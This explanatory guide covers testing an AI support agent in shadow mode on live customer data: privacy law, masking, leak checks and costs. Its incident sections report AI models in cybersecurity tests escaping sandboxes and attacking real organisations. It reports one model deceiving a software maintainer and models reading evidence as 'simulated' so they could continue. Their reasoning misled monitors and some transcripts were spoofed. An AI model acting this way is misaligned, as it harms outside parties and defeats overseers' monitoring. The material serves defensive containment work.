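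In September 2019, an ethical hacker told Digi that he had gained access to data on around 322,000 people, and sent a line from the test database as proof. Digi closed the hole, deleted the database and reported the breach. The Hungarian data protection authority found that Digi had kept this copy of the data for nearly 18 months without a purpose, and fined it 100 million forint, about 248,000 euros. According to the law firm Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, the authority also found that the failure to delete the copy had directly allowed the breach. Digi challenged the decision, and a Budapest court asked the EU court how to interpret two GDPR rules.

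Under the first rule, purpose limitation, a company may reuse personal data for a new purpose only if that purpose is compatible with the original one, unless the customer consents or a law provides for the reuse. In the CJEU's *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022), the judges held that copying records into a new database is further processing, even when the data stays within the company. They listed five factors for judging compatibility:

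- the link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context in which the company collected the data, including its relationship with the customers
- the nature of the data, especially whether it is sensitive
- the possible consequences for the customers
- safeguards such as encryption

Digi had collected the data to sign and carry out subscription contracts. The Court saw a specific link between that purpose and the tests, since errors in the subscriber database could harm the service customers had paid for. It also said such tests did not go against what customers could expect. The first rule therefore does not forbid a test copy whose purpose is compatible with the original one. The Court left the final assessment to the Budapest judges.

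Digi did much worse on the second rule, storage limitation. The Court held that a company may not keep a test copy for longer than it needs to run the tests and correct the errors. Digi argued that it had forgotten to delete the data, but the Court dismissed this as irrelevant. A copy that was lawful at first can become unlawful if the company keeps it too long, and the company has to be able to show why it needs the data.

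The storage ruling applies almost directly to a shadow copy, but the purpose ruling applies less clearly. Digi was repairing a system its customers already depended on, while the shop is testing a program that may take over some of its staff's work. In the shop's favour, the agent works on Hofer's own complaint, and an untested agent could treat customers like her badly. But she may not expect her complaint, which mentions her daughter's stay in hospital, to reach a model provider. The shop could reasonably defend a short trial with few records, good safeguards and prompt deletion. Copying the records of a third of all customers to test 300 complaints would be hard to defend, because the GDPR also limits personal data to what the purpose requires.

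Before the trial starts, the shop should write down its purpose and when that purpose ends. For most complaints, it ends once the team has compared the agent's decision with the staff member's. Keeping a case in the evaluation set after that needs a separate reason and end date.

### What masking does to the late parcel

The simplest way to expose less is subsetting, which means copying only some of the records. It protects only the people whose records are left out. The team also has to follow the links between tables when choosing records, because an order without its payment is useless to a support agent.

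Masking protects the people who remain by replacing their details with altered or invented ones. If the shop masks each system separately, the case may stop making sense.

| Field | Real value | Masked value | What the agent may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name on the order and on the ticket | Ines Hofer on both | Clara Lang on the order, Petra Wolf on the ticket | The person complaining is not the buyer |
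| Postcode | 1070 Vienna | 8010 Graz | The courier, whose page shows 1070, went to the wrong city |
| Promised and actual delivery | 6 March, 11 March | 19 March, 8 March | The parcel came early, so no refund is due |
| Complaint text | A late present for a child in hospital | "[removed]" | There is nothing to apologise for |

In each row, the agent would reason sensibly from false information, and the team might blame the model.

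The shop can fix the names by giving each customer one substitute name and using it everywhere. It should look up the substitute by customer number, because the ticket system may store "I. Hofer" where the order has the full name. It can also move all of a customer's dates by the same number of days. Moving them back by 21 days puts the promised delivery on 13 February and the actual one on 18 February. The parcel is still five days late, and the weekdays stay the same.

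If the team moved the dates in a live case back, it would have to move the agent's clock back too, or a deadline for complaints might seem to have passed. The courier's live page would also need the new dates. It is easier to leave the dates alone during the live run and shift them later in the evaluation set, where the team has saved every reply and can change them all together. The team can therefore mask the evaluation set much more heavily than the live run, which is useful because it keeps the evaluation set longer.

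Personal data is hardest to remove from free text. A program can find "Ines Hofer" in the complaint because the order contains the same name, but it may miss the neighbour who took in the parcel or a phone number with unusual spacing. Deleting every sentence that might identify somebody is safer, but it may remove the reason a staff member added a kind word or gave a larger refund.

Synthetic data avoids these repairs by using invented customers whose records follow the patterns of real ones. It suits early tests of the agent's tools, but it cannot replace live complaints in a shadow run. No staff member handles an invented customer's complaint, so the team has no decision to compare with the agent's. Synthetic data also isn't automatically anonymous. The EDPB warns that someone with extra information may be able to query it and learn something new about a particular person.

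### Taking out the name is not enough

Masked data can still be personal data. Suppose the shop delivers 10,000 parcels a day, spread evenly over 1,000 postcodes, and its prices take 200 equally common values. Hofer's postcode then receives ten parcels on 11 March. The chance that none of the other nine has the same price is (199/200)⁹, or about 96%. Someone who knows where she lives, when her parcel came and what it cost could almost certainly find her record without her name.

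The shop could keep only the month and sort prices into ten equally common bands. About 30 parcels would then share each combination of postcode, month and price band. But the agent could no longer tell that the parcel was five days late, or whether 40 euros was more than the customer had paid.

Small changes to the data may do little to stop people from being identified. The EDPB's warning about inaccurate data cites Narayanan and Shmatikov's 2008 study of film ratings from about 500,000 Netflix subscribers. Knowing eight ratings and their dates was enough to single out 99% of the records, even if two ratings were wrong and the dates were up to 14 days off.

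The EDPB proposes three tests for anonymous data. No combination of values should be unique to one person, nobody should be able to link a record to other data about the same person, and nobody should be able to infer anything specific and meaningful about that person from the record. Data that passes all three tests is anonymous, and data that fails any of them needs a closer look. The risk of identification must be insignificant in practice for every person in the data, though it doesn't have to be zero. The EDPB also expects AI agents to make identification faster and cheaper.

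A shadow case will rarely be anonymous, because it combines an order, a payment and a message in the customer's own words, and the team has to match it to what staff did for the same customer. The trial's overall results, such as how often the agent and the staff chose the same refund, are more likely to be anonymous, but a category with only one customer in it can still identify that customer.

### Pseudonyms and the model provider

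Pseudonymisation replaces identifying details with codes or invented names and keeps the key elsewhere, so the shop can reverse it. During the run, the gateway can change "Ines Hofer" to "Clara Lang" before the text goes to the model provider, and change the name back in any tool call that has to reach a real system. The agent can then read live records without the provider receiving the customer's name, unless the gateway misses it in the free text.

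Whether such prompts count as personal data depends on who holds them. Wery (2025), in *Pseudonymisation*, reports an EU Court of Justice ruling that pseudonymised data can stop being personal for a recipient. Under the EDPB's reading of the law, the ruling mostly does not exempt the provider, because when one company processes data on another's behalf, regulators judge the data from the point of view of the company that gives the instructions. In the EDPB's example, an online retailer sends customer records to an agency for analysis. The retailer can identify the customers, so the records are personal data for both companies.

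A model provider that only answers the shop's requests is in the same position as the agency. The shop still needs the same contract and safeguards as for unmasked prompts, and pseudonyms mainly reduce the damage if the provider has a breach. Under the same ruling, the duty to tell customers who will receive their data depends on whether the data was personal for the shop when the shop collected it, so the shop's privacy notice should cover the provider even if the provider sees only pseudonyms.

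Pseudonyms do help with the purpose rule from the Digi case, because they can make a new use of data easier to reconcile with the original purpose, according to SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities*. But the guidelines it covers are a draft from early 2025, before the ruling Wery describes, and the EDPB was still working on them in February 2026 (Inside Privacy, *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation*, 2026). The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation are also a draft, with a consultation ending on 30 October (Inside Privacy, *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*, 2026).

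The GDPR may also change. In October 2026, the EU's member states agreed their position on a proposal to amend it. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, they want to keep the current definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation. They still have to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament, so for now a shop has to follow the existing law.

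### Rules for cards, health records and test systems

Some security standards cover live data in test systems. The US standards agency, NIST, includes control SA-3(2) in its catalogue of safeguards, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. As quoted in myctrl.tools' *SA-3(2) Use Of Live Or Operational Data*, the control requires organisations to approve, document and control any use of live data before production, and to protect the test environment at the same level as that data. Australia's government security manual has a similar rule, according to myctrl.tools' *ISM-1420*.

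These rules don't mention shadow runs, which give live data to an agent that is still being tested, but it is safer to assume they apply. If only a few employees can open customer records in production, the shadow log and the reviewer's screen need equally strict access limits.

The payment card industry's standard, PCI DSS, is stricter. Its current wording, given in WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.5*, bans live card numbers from pre-production environments unless those environments belong to the protected card system and meet all the standard's requirements. An older version, 3.2.1, had no such exception, according to Cloudaware's *6.5.5 Live PANs are not used in pre-production environments*. Even an expired card may count as live. The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 6.5.5* explains that the same number is often reissued with a new expiry date, so the company has to confirm that the old number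 can't be used for payments or fraud.

The support agent needs only a payment reference to issue a refund, so its tools should never return a card number. A customer may still type one into a complaint, so the gateway should remove card numbers from incoming text before it reaches the log or the provider.

Read-through also raises a problem under PCI DSS. WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.3* calls for access controls that separate pre-production from production, and a shadow agent that reads live orders connects the two. A gateway with read-only credentials provides some separation, but before the trial the shop should ask its assessor whether that is enough.

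HIPAA, the US health privacy law, has no separate rule for test systems, so its ordinary rules on patient data also apply to a shadow run. They stop applying once the data no longer identifies anyone, which is why Rijo (2026), in *Explaining de-identification*, calls the purpose of de-identification legal rather than technical. HIPAA accepts two methods of de-identification. An expert can determine that the risk of identification is very small, or the company can remove 18 kinds of identifiers, including names, email addresses and every part of a date except the year. The second method would make the late-parcel case useless for an online pharmacy, because its agent would know only that the medicine was due and arrived in 2026.

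### Getting the data out again

Every place in the table of Hofer's data needs an expiry date, set the day the team creates it, and a scheduled job that deletes the data on that date. Digi's excuse shows what can happen when somebody has to remember to delete it. The team can delete a branch when its run ends, and the log once it has compared the decisions and settled any disagreements, perhaps after 30 days. For the evaluation set, the team can keep only the cases that test something new, mask them heavily and review the list twice a year.

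A customer may also ask the shop to delete her data before then. The team must delete it from the shadow log as well as from production, but a search of the log for "Ines Hofer" finds nothing if her name was replaced with "Clara Lang". The team therefore needs a protected register that links each customer number to the runs that used it. It needs the same register to answer requests to see the data. PPC Land's *European data regulators release updated pseudonymisation guidelines for 2025* notes that people keep their right of access to pseudonymised data unless the company shows it can't identify them.

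*How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows* (Kota, 2026) recommends testing whether deletion requests reach every copy, because a confirmation message is weak evidence that they did. The shop could send an invented customer's complaint through a shadow run, request deletion of that customer's data and then search all five places for it. Kota also describes the case of Everalbum, a photo storage company that the US Federal Trade Commission accused of keeping photos after users deactivated their accounts. The resulting order required Everalbum to delete the photos and the models and algorithms it had developed with them. A shop that trains its next agent on shadow logs could face a similar demand, so it should remove customers' details from the logs before training.

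Reviewers often need less than the full record. To judge the 40-euro refund, they need the delivery dates, the price, the complaint and the agent's email, but not the customer's street or phone number. The screen can hide those fields and record who opens them.

The shop's scheduled job can't delete what the model provider has stored. The contract should therefore state how long the provider keeps prompts, who may read them, and whether it may train its own models on them. Because the parties can change or ignore contract terms, the EDPB regards them as a supplement to technical measures. The shop can also use different pseudonyms for the provider than in its own systems. ICTRecht's *Pseudonymisation* explains that this limits the harm from a breach at the outside company, as long as the key hasn't leaked too.

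## How does a team check that nothing gets out?

A shadow environment depends on many settings, and one mistake can let the agent reach real customers without anybody noticing. In 2026, Anthropic discovered that its models had attacked real organisations from test environments it believed had no internet connection. A team therefore has to try to get something out of its own environment before the run, and keep watching for leaks during it.

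### Four incidents behind a sentence in the prompt

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well the model can attack computer systems. The model receives a fictional scenario and has to find a piece of data hidden on another machine. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which such a test reached real systems. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. One outside partner had built all the environments.

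The incidents happened in seven runs, each involving roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In four of them, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. In the other two, an internal research model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems.

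Anthropic did not notice any of this at the time. It started looking after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs that had found three incidents by the day after the review began. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had detected the activity.

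The review missed the fourth incident because the AI agent used to search for relevant transcripts overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found those runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one of them contained the incident, which dated from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed some. Anthropic found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

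Reading transcripts is a poor way to discover an open internet connection. The first review found six harmful runs among 141,006. A reviewer who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. Trying to open an outside web page from inside the environment would probably have exposed the fault in seconds. Anthropic also says checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped.

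### An open connection at AISI

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a different problem in July. It had given its agents internet access on purpose, so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of them, agents went beyond the task and took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

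The behaviour began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual outgoing traffic, and staff ended all the runs within an hour. AISI had no dedicated monitoring of the runs themselves, and says such monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. It also admits that it had judged open access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It has since searched around 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

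A shadow run can go wrong in both ways. The team opens some connections on purpose, as in AISI's tests, because the agent has to read live orders, and it believes others are closed, as in Anthropic's.

### What carries over to an office agent

Both organisations were running cybersecurity tests in which the agents had to break into something, with the usual safeguards against misuse switched off. Anthropic thinks agents are unlikely to attack real targets in ordinary use, and AISI saw no clear sign of this outside testing. The shop's agent has to resolve a complaint, so the rates at which these models attacked real targets are a poor guide to how often it would misbehave.

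The configuration mistake does carry over to the shop, because it doesn't depend on the task. It could do more damage there, since the agent starts with working credentials for live systems.

Agents in shadow may also show some willingness to push past limits. Anthropic simulated ordinary software, data and operations tasks that a model could not finish without probing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs and Claude Opus 5 in 15%, while the newer Mythos 5.1 never did. A shadow run can create the same kind of dead end if it blocks a refund that the agent needs to finish its task. *What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026) relays a report from OpenAI that a research model, given the task of identifying a blog post's author, reached an outside service from a sandbox meant to keep it offline.

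### What the models believed

In July, Anthropic wrote that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the exercise. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intend. In September, Anthropic withdrew the claim about what the models believed because that claim was based on the models' written reasoning.

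Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic showed the same tool results one at a time to separate copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. In its reasoning during the run, the model had clearly identified the systems as real for only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also replayed the run with added signs that the target was real. At one decision point, these signs raised the share of replies acknowledging that possibility from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about 45% of the time either way. It dropped its original plan only when the results included an explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays.

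Anthropic now thinks the model read the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues found something similar at AISI, where Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. If the support agent writes "this is only a trial, so no money will move", the team still doesn't know where the refund went. The agent may be right, since agents do sometimes notice an artificial setting, but the team can only find out by checking the payment provider's records.

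A prompt can't seal an environment either. "You do not have internet access" is a claim that becomes false if somebody misconfigures the network. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises testers to write an instruction instead, such as "You should not access the internet". This is better, but its effect can fade quickly. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the permitted targets just before Mythos 5's next step, the model stopped 90% of the time, compared with 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

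### Attempt a write that should fail

Before the first complaint, a tester at the shop can use the agent's machine and credentials to request a one-cent refund on an order the shop placed with itself. If the block doesn't work, the shop has paid itself a cent. The tester should send the request both through the gateway, which should return a stub reply as it does for every write, and directly to the payment provider, where the request should be refused.

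Both results are easy to misread. A stub reply looks like success, so the tester has to check in the provider's own records that no refund exists. A refusal counts only if the reason is a missing permission. If the provider answers "amount too small", it may never have checked the agent's rights, and a 40-euro refund might still go through. The tester can rule this out by repeating the request with an employee's credentials. If the one-cent refund then goes through, the agent's request failed for lack of permission.

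Every tool on the list of writes needs an attempt like this. Convective's *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?*, a consultancy's guide to coding agents, also suggests having the agent try to read a forbidden folder, contact a blocked address and use a credential it shouldn't have. Before running these tests, the team should confirm from a fresh session that the agent program has loaded its rules. GitHub released a checker for the settings of its Copilot coding assistant in September, because a badly formatted file can keep the rules from taking effect.

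Anthropic asks outside testers of its unreleased models to go further and let the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox itself. The model first examines the sandbox's configuration and then tries to escape, without internet access and under close human supervision. A support agent with six fixed tools probably doesn't need this test, but it would be sensible for an agent that writes and runs its own code.

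Attempted writes test only the routes somebody thought of. They don't reveal a read that changes something, a tool missing from the list, or a key with broader access in a forgotten file.

### Block outgoing traffic by default

Egress is network traffic that leaves the agent's environment. Anthropic now wants cybersecurity tests to block all egress by default except the connection to the model, and to keep the key for that connection outside the environment. A shadow run needs a few more connections. The agent's machine should be able to reach the model provider and the gateway, and the gateway should be able to reach the order database, the ticket system, the payment provider and the courier's tracking page. The firewall blocks every other address.

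The shop can test this by setting up a web address outside its network that records every contact. The tester then tries to reach it from the agent's machine, using each program the agent can run and every kind of network traffic, since a rule that covers only web requests may leave other services open. The record should stay empty. The tester should also run this test on the gateway and on any copied business application, because scheduled jobs in the copy make their own connections. Convective points out that Copilot's local sandbox doesn't apply to sessions in the cloud or on remote machines, and recommends listing every place where an agent can run and marking the ones the rules cover.

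A default block on network traffic can't distinguish reads from writes at a permitted address, detect a customer's details inside a permitted request, or stop tools that run on the model provider's servers.

### Plant records that nobody else touches

The shop can create a few fake customers, each with an order, a payment from the shop's own card and an email address that only the team reads. The team mixes a complaint from one of these customers in with the real complaints sent to the agent, and tells staff not to handle it. If an email arrives at that customer's address, or 40 euros arrive on the card, something got out. The test detects this even when the cause is an automated rule that the team didn't know about. Giving each fake customer one email address in the order database and another in the ticket system helps the team trace a message to its source.

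Like the placeholder refund number, these records should carry a mark that only the team recognises. Creating them changes production slightly, so the shop has to keep them out of its sales figures and make sure the warehouse doesn't ship the orders.

A single invented complaint exposes a fault that affects every case. If the fault affects only a share p of cases, chosen at random, then n invented complaints expose it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a fault in 5% of cases, 20 complaints give a 64% chance of detection and 59 give a 95% chance. Real faults usually depend on something specific, such as a customer having two open orders, so the invented cases should vary as much as real ones do.

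Staff don't work on the invented orders, so the shop can also use them to compare production before and after a run. It can compute a fingerprint of each order, a short code that changes if any of the order's contents change, before the agent starts and again after it finishes. It should first do this for a day with the agent switched off, to find fields that change by themselves, such as a counter of days since the order was placed.

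The comparison misses changes that the agent reverses between the two readings, and messages that the system sends without saving a copy.

### Compare two sets of logs

To check what happened to real customers, the shop can compare the gateway's log with the logs of the systems that receive its requests, because tests with invented customers don't cover the real ones.

| Gateway's log | Payment provider's log | What it means |
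|---|---|---|
| Payment lookup, forwarded | Payment lookup | Works as intended |
| Refund, held back | Nothing | Works as intended |
| Refund, held back | Refund | The gateway recorded the call and let it through |
| Nothing | Any request with the agent's key | Something bypassed the gateway, or someone else has the key |
| Payment lookup, forwarded | Nothing | One of the logs is incomplete, or the reply came from somewhere else |

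The comparison works only if the agent has its own key at each service. If it shares a key with staff, the provider's log won't show which refunds the agent made.

The agent's own transcript can't replace either log. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. A gateway's log is harder to falsify because the agent can't write to it directly, and the provider's log is on machines that the shop doesn't control.

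Some services don't log reads, and others make their logs available only hours later. The courier probably won't show the shop its logs. For these systems, the shop can only check what its own firewall let out.

### Watch the run as it happens

Checks before a run only show how the environment responded to the attempts someone made at the time. Over the next few hours, the agent may try something else, or a colleague may change a setting. Anthropic has since built a classifier, a program that separates acceptable actions from suspicious ones, for its internal tests. When a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. AISI also added live monitoring, tightened internet controls and redesigned its tests before resuming most of its work, according to its paper *Building a more secure environment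 for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

The agent's reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, which reviews transcripts after the fact, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only around 1% of the actions, because the model's statements that everything was simulated led it to classify the actions as allowed. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The problem may get worse, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

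A shadow run can mostly avoid this problem, because its monitor has much less to judge. In a cybersecurity test, some attacks are part of the exercise and others are not. The automatic mode of Claude Code would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the internal research model's, possibly because that run looked so much like a normal exercise. In shadow, no write may reach a live system, so the monitor can follow fixed rules and ignore the agent's explanations. It should raise an alarm in these cases:

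- A receiving system records a write made with the agent's credentials.
- The agent's machine tries to contact an address that isn't on its list.
- A message or payment reaches one of the invented customers.

The agent is supposed to send refund requests to the gateway, so these don't raise an alarm. Ordinary software on the machine may trigger the second rule by checking for updates, so the team should turn off such programs before the run. The monitor needs testing too, and the team can use the one-cent refund for this. When the employee's version of the request succeeds, the tester can have the monitor treat the employee's key as the agent's and see whether the alarm goes off.

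A live monitor covers only the systems it's connected to. Some effects appear only after the agent has finished, such as a queued email that goes out at midnight, so the monitor should stay on for at least a day after the last case.

### When to repeat the checks, and when to stop

The team should put the attempted writes and connections in a script and rerun it after every change to a tool, a key or the configuration, and after each refresh of a copy. Convective warns that a rule that worked at first can quietly stop applying after a tool update. Vendors also change defaults. Since 22 October, Copilot features that a company hasn't configured, including MCP servers, follow the company's global default policy. The team may not hear of such a change, so it should also run the script every night.

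The script can also save a fingerprint of the configuration it tested, so that the agent program won't start with a different one. A sandbox should also stop with an error if it can't apply its rules, as GitHub's local sandbox for Copilot does. Some other tools keep running without protection.

If a check fails, the team should stop the run immediately, even if the agent hasn't finished the day's complaints. Closing the agent program may not be enough, because queued messages and scheduled jobs can continue without it. The team has to close the gateway, withdraw the agent's keys at every service and save the logs. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), which covers higher-risk cybersecurity tests, recommends using short-lived credentials that operators can withdraw quickly and rehearsing the emergency shutdown. The shop could rehearse on a quiet morning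 and time how long it takes for the provider to reject the agent's key.

The team then has to find out what the agent has affected since the last successful check. If the agent handles 300 complaints in an eight-hour day, a nightly check leaves up to 300 cases to examine, and an hourly check leaves up to about 38. The search should start with every write made to the receiving systems under the agent's credentials, rather than a list of runs the team thinks were exposed. Anthropic's first search started from such a list, which didn't include the January incident.

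## What does it cost, and which combination suits which agent?

Most of the cost of a shadow run is people's time. Developers build and repair the replies that the agent receives, and reviewers read how the agent responded to them. How much a team should build depends on what its agent can write to, and on whether the team could learn the same things from a small live trial for less money.

### What a team pays for

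Hardly anyone has published what a shadow environment costs, so a team has to use figures from related work. There seems to be no published price for the privacy review or for an adapter, the gateway code that recognises a tool's calls and forwards them or holds them back.

The price of website copies sold for training agents gives a rough idea of what a simulator costs. SemiAnalysis reports that these copies often cost about $20,000 per site and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. Epoch AI gives the example of an Airbnb copy with realistic listings, prices and filters. The shop's simulator should cost much less, because it needs only a few of the payment provider's functions and no web pages. But unlike the buyer of a training copy, the shop has to update its simulator whenever the provider changes its rules.

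Nobody seems to have measured that upkeep either. The closest evidence comes from *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026), which reports an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the previous 12 months, 47% of their companies had replaced the model in a live system and kept the application around it. Of those companies, 70% needed a few weeks or more of extra engineering, and 13% needed almost none. The survey didn't measure the work of repairing stub replies, but it suggests that many teams will want another shadow run within a year or two and should keep the environment working until then.

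*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 153 everyday tasks on live websites, such as ordering food or applying for a job. The average model bill per task ranged from $0.11 to $7.51. These tasks used between 1.2 and 5.8 million tokens each, far more than a support agent should need for four tool calls. A shadow run saves no labour to offset its bill, because the shop still pays staff to handle the same complaints.

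Copies add little to the bill if the database supports branches. The cost of reading the results is harder to reduce. In Dialpad's tests of support agents, Laskar and colleagues had five language models judge the same conversations. Pairs of judges had an average Cohen's kappa of 0.524 on whether a conversation passed, where 0 means the agreement expected by chance and 1 means full agreement. Fixed rules could not replace the judges, because they passed many conversations that the judges failed. Someone who knows the refund policy therefore has to read at least part of the log.

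### An estimate for twelve tools

Suppose the support agent grows to twelve tools. Six only read data. Of the six that write, two have vendor test accounts and one has a dry-run mode. The other three, which close tickets, book courier collections and order replacements from a supplier, have neither and need simulators.

Every number below is an assumption. A developer costs 600 euros a day and a reviewer costs 40 euros an hour. The team runs the agent on 1,000 of the month's 6,000 complaints. For each complaint the agent handles, the model costs 50 cents and a reviewer spends six minutes.

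| Part | Assumed work in the first month | First month | Each later month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway, logs and leak checks | 8 days | €4,800 | €600 |
| Six reads | Half a day each | €1,800 | €300 |
| Two writes with test accounts | 2 days each | €2,400 | €300 |
| One write with a dry run | 2 days | €1,200 | €300 |
| Three simulators | 8 days each | €14,400 | €1,800 |
| Privacy review | 4 days | €2,400 | €300 |
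| Copies and storage | None | €200 | €200 |
| Model use | None | €500 | €500 |
| Reading the results | 100 hours | €4,000 | €4,000 |
| Total | | €31,700 | €8,300 |

The three simulators account for 45% of the first month's cost. They would still be the largest item if each took three days instead of eight. If the environment stays in use, the total cost of reading passes that of the simulators in the sixth month. If reviewers read all 6,000 complaints, reading would be the largest cost from the start, at 24,000 euros a month.

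Both large costs can be reduced. A write needs a simulator only if the agent looks at the result later or if the real system often refuses the request. If the supplier's orders meet one of these conditions but tickets and collections don't, stub replies can replace the simulators for tickets and collections. Each stub takes a day to write, and the change saves 8,400 euros.

Reviewers can also skip most cases in which the agent and the staff member chose the same refund. If the two agree on 700 of the 1,000 complaints, the team could read the 300 disagreements and one in ten of the agreements, which would take 37 hours and cost 1,480 euros. Reading some agreements is still useful because an agent can pick the right refund but write a rude email.

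### Matching the technique to the write

| Kind of write | Suitable combination | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Internal records, such as orders and tickets | A branch for each case, with its outside connections disarmed; a stub reply if the vendor allows no copy | The agent often rereads these records, and later steps depend on what it wrote |
| Messages to customers | Hold the message back, store its text and report that the mail server accepted it | Nobody can recall an email, and a live agent learns little from the mail server's reply |
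| Payments | Hold the payment back and reply from a dry run or a small coded simulator; use a test account to check the format | Refusals change what the agent should do next, and the company cannot copy the provider's records |
| Code | A private working copy, with a disposable repository for testing the writes | Files are cheap to copy, and tests run on the copy give real results |
| Infrastructure | The server's own dry run, with a disposable test system for steps that build on each other | The server applies rules that a team would struggle to reproduce, but a dry run creates nothing for the next step |
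| Actions in a browser, on a site with no programming interface | Allow a short list of sites and block the request that submits each form | A click doesn't show whether it reads or writes, and the company cannot branch someone else's website |

Every combination in the table should include read-only credentials and a firewall. An agent with a few short tasks can manage with the cheaper options, but one that makes 20 writes per case needs more faithful replies, because the chance of getting at least one unfaithful reply grows with each write.

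### Agents that work through a browser

Suppose the courier accepts claims for late parcels only through a form on its website. The agent must open the site in a browser, log in with the shop's account, fill in the form and press a button. Its tools are now "click", "type" and "scroll", so a list of which tools read and which write no longer helps. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same click tool may read an email or delete it, depending on where on the page the agent clicks. Even one button can have different effects, because what an action does on a website can depend on who is logged in, what happened earlier in the session and what other services have changed (*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, 2026).

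Meng and colleagues therefore check the requests the browser sends to the site's servers. Whichever clicks led to it, a request usually has a recognisable meaning, such as adding a login key to an account. Their system slowed the browser by 7.25% to 15%. It also needs a map of each site, listing the site's requests and what they do. Meng and colleagues hope website owners will publish these maps, as many sites already publish instructions for search engines. Until then, the shop has to make its own map of the courier's site and update it when the site changes.

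Blocking every request of a type meant for writing would be simpler, but it would break the page. Zhang and colleagues examined 177,687 such requests that ClawBench had let through. Of these, 57.1% went to tracking and advertising services. Another 41.5% were security checks or requests that fetched data, and a page may never load without them.

ClawBench blocks one request per task instead. A person first completes the task and identifies the request that would place the order or send the application. When an agent sends a matching request, the system records its contents and stops it. All other requests reach the live site. The block worked in all 153 human runs and never stopped ordinary navigation. In the agents' runs, 464 of the requests that went through contained words such as "submit" or "payment", but the researchers found none that had completed an order or done anything similarly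 irreversible.

This is good evidence for the method, but the tasks were favourable to it. The researchers had excluded any task whose effects they could not contain by blocking a single request, including tasks with several irreversible steps or uncontrolled changes to account settings. Their standard for side effects is also looser than that of a shadow run. Agents could log in and put goods in a basket, which may well lead a shop that has an email address for the account to send a reminder. One agent also opened a new account with the scheduling service Doodle before reaching the blocked request.

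Forms can also send data before anyone submits them. In one run, an agent was still typing a delivery address when the checkout page sent a provisional order without the city or phone number. ClawBench treated this as the final request. A shadow log could record it as a completed purchase, so the team has to check a blocked request's contents as well as its URL.

Agents also move to sites they weren't sent to. One agent, asked to apply for a flat through the property site Zillow, met a bot check and switched to a different rental site. A block written for Zillow's application form would not recognise a message sent through the other site, so the firewall should allow only the sites on the team's list. Bot checks are also a problem in themselves, and appeared in 8 of 26 failed runs that the researchers read closely. If the courier locked the shop's account after a series of suspicious visits,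 staff would lose access too.

Undoing an agent's actions in the browser is unreliable. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) sorts the effects of page elements into local, external and undetermined. A change to stored browser data counts as local because software can restore the old value. Loading a new page inside a frame is undetermined because it may also send something out. Rebuilding a page's text and layout also doesn't restore everything the application had in memory.

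The shop's best option is to let the agent work on the courier's site and end the run just before it submits the claim. This should still cover most of the task, since *Skim* (2026), a system for speeding up web agents, observes that tasks ending in a write usually consist mostly of searching, comparing and navigating. If the agent has to continue past the submission, the team needs an imitation of the confirmation page.

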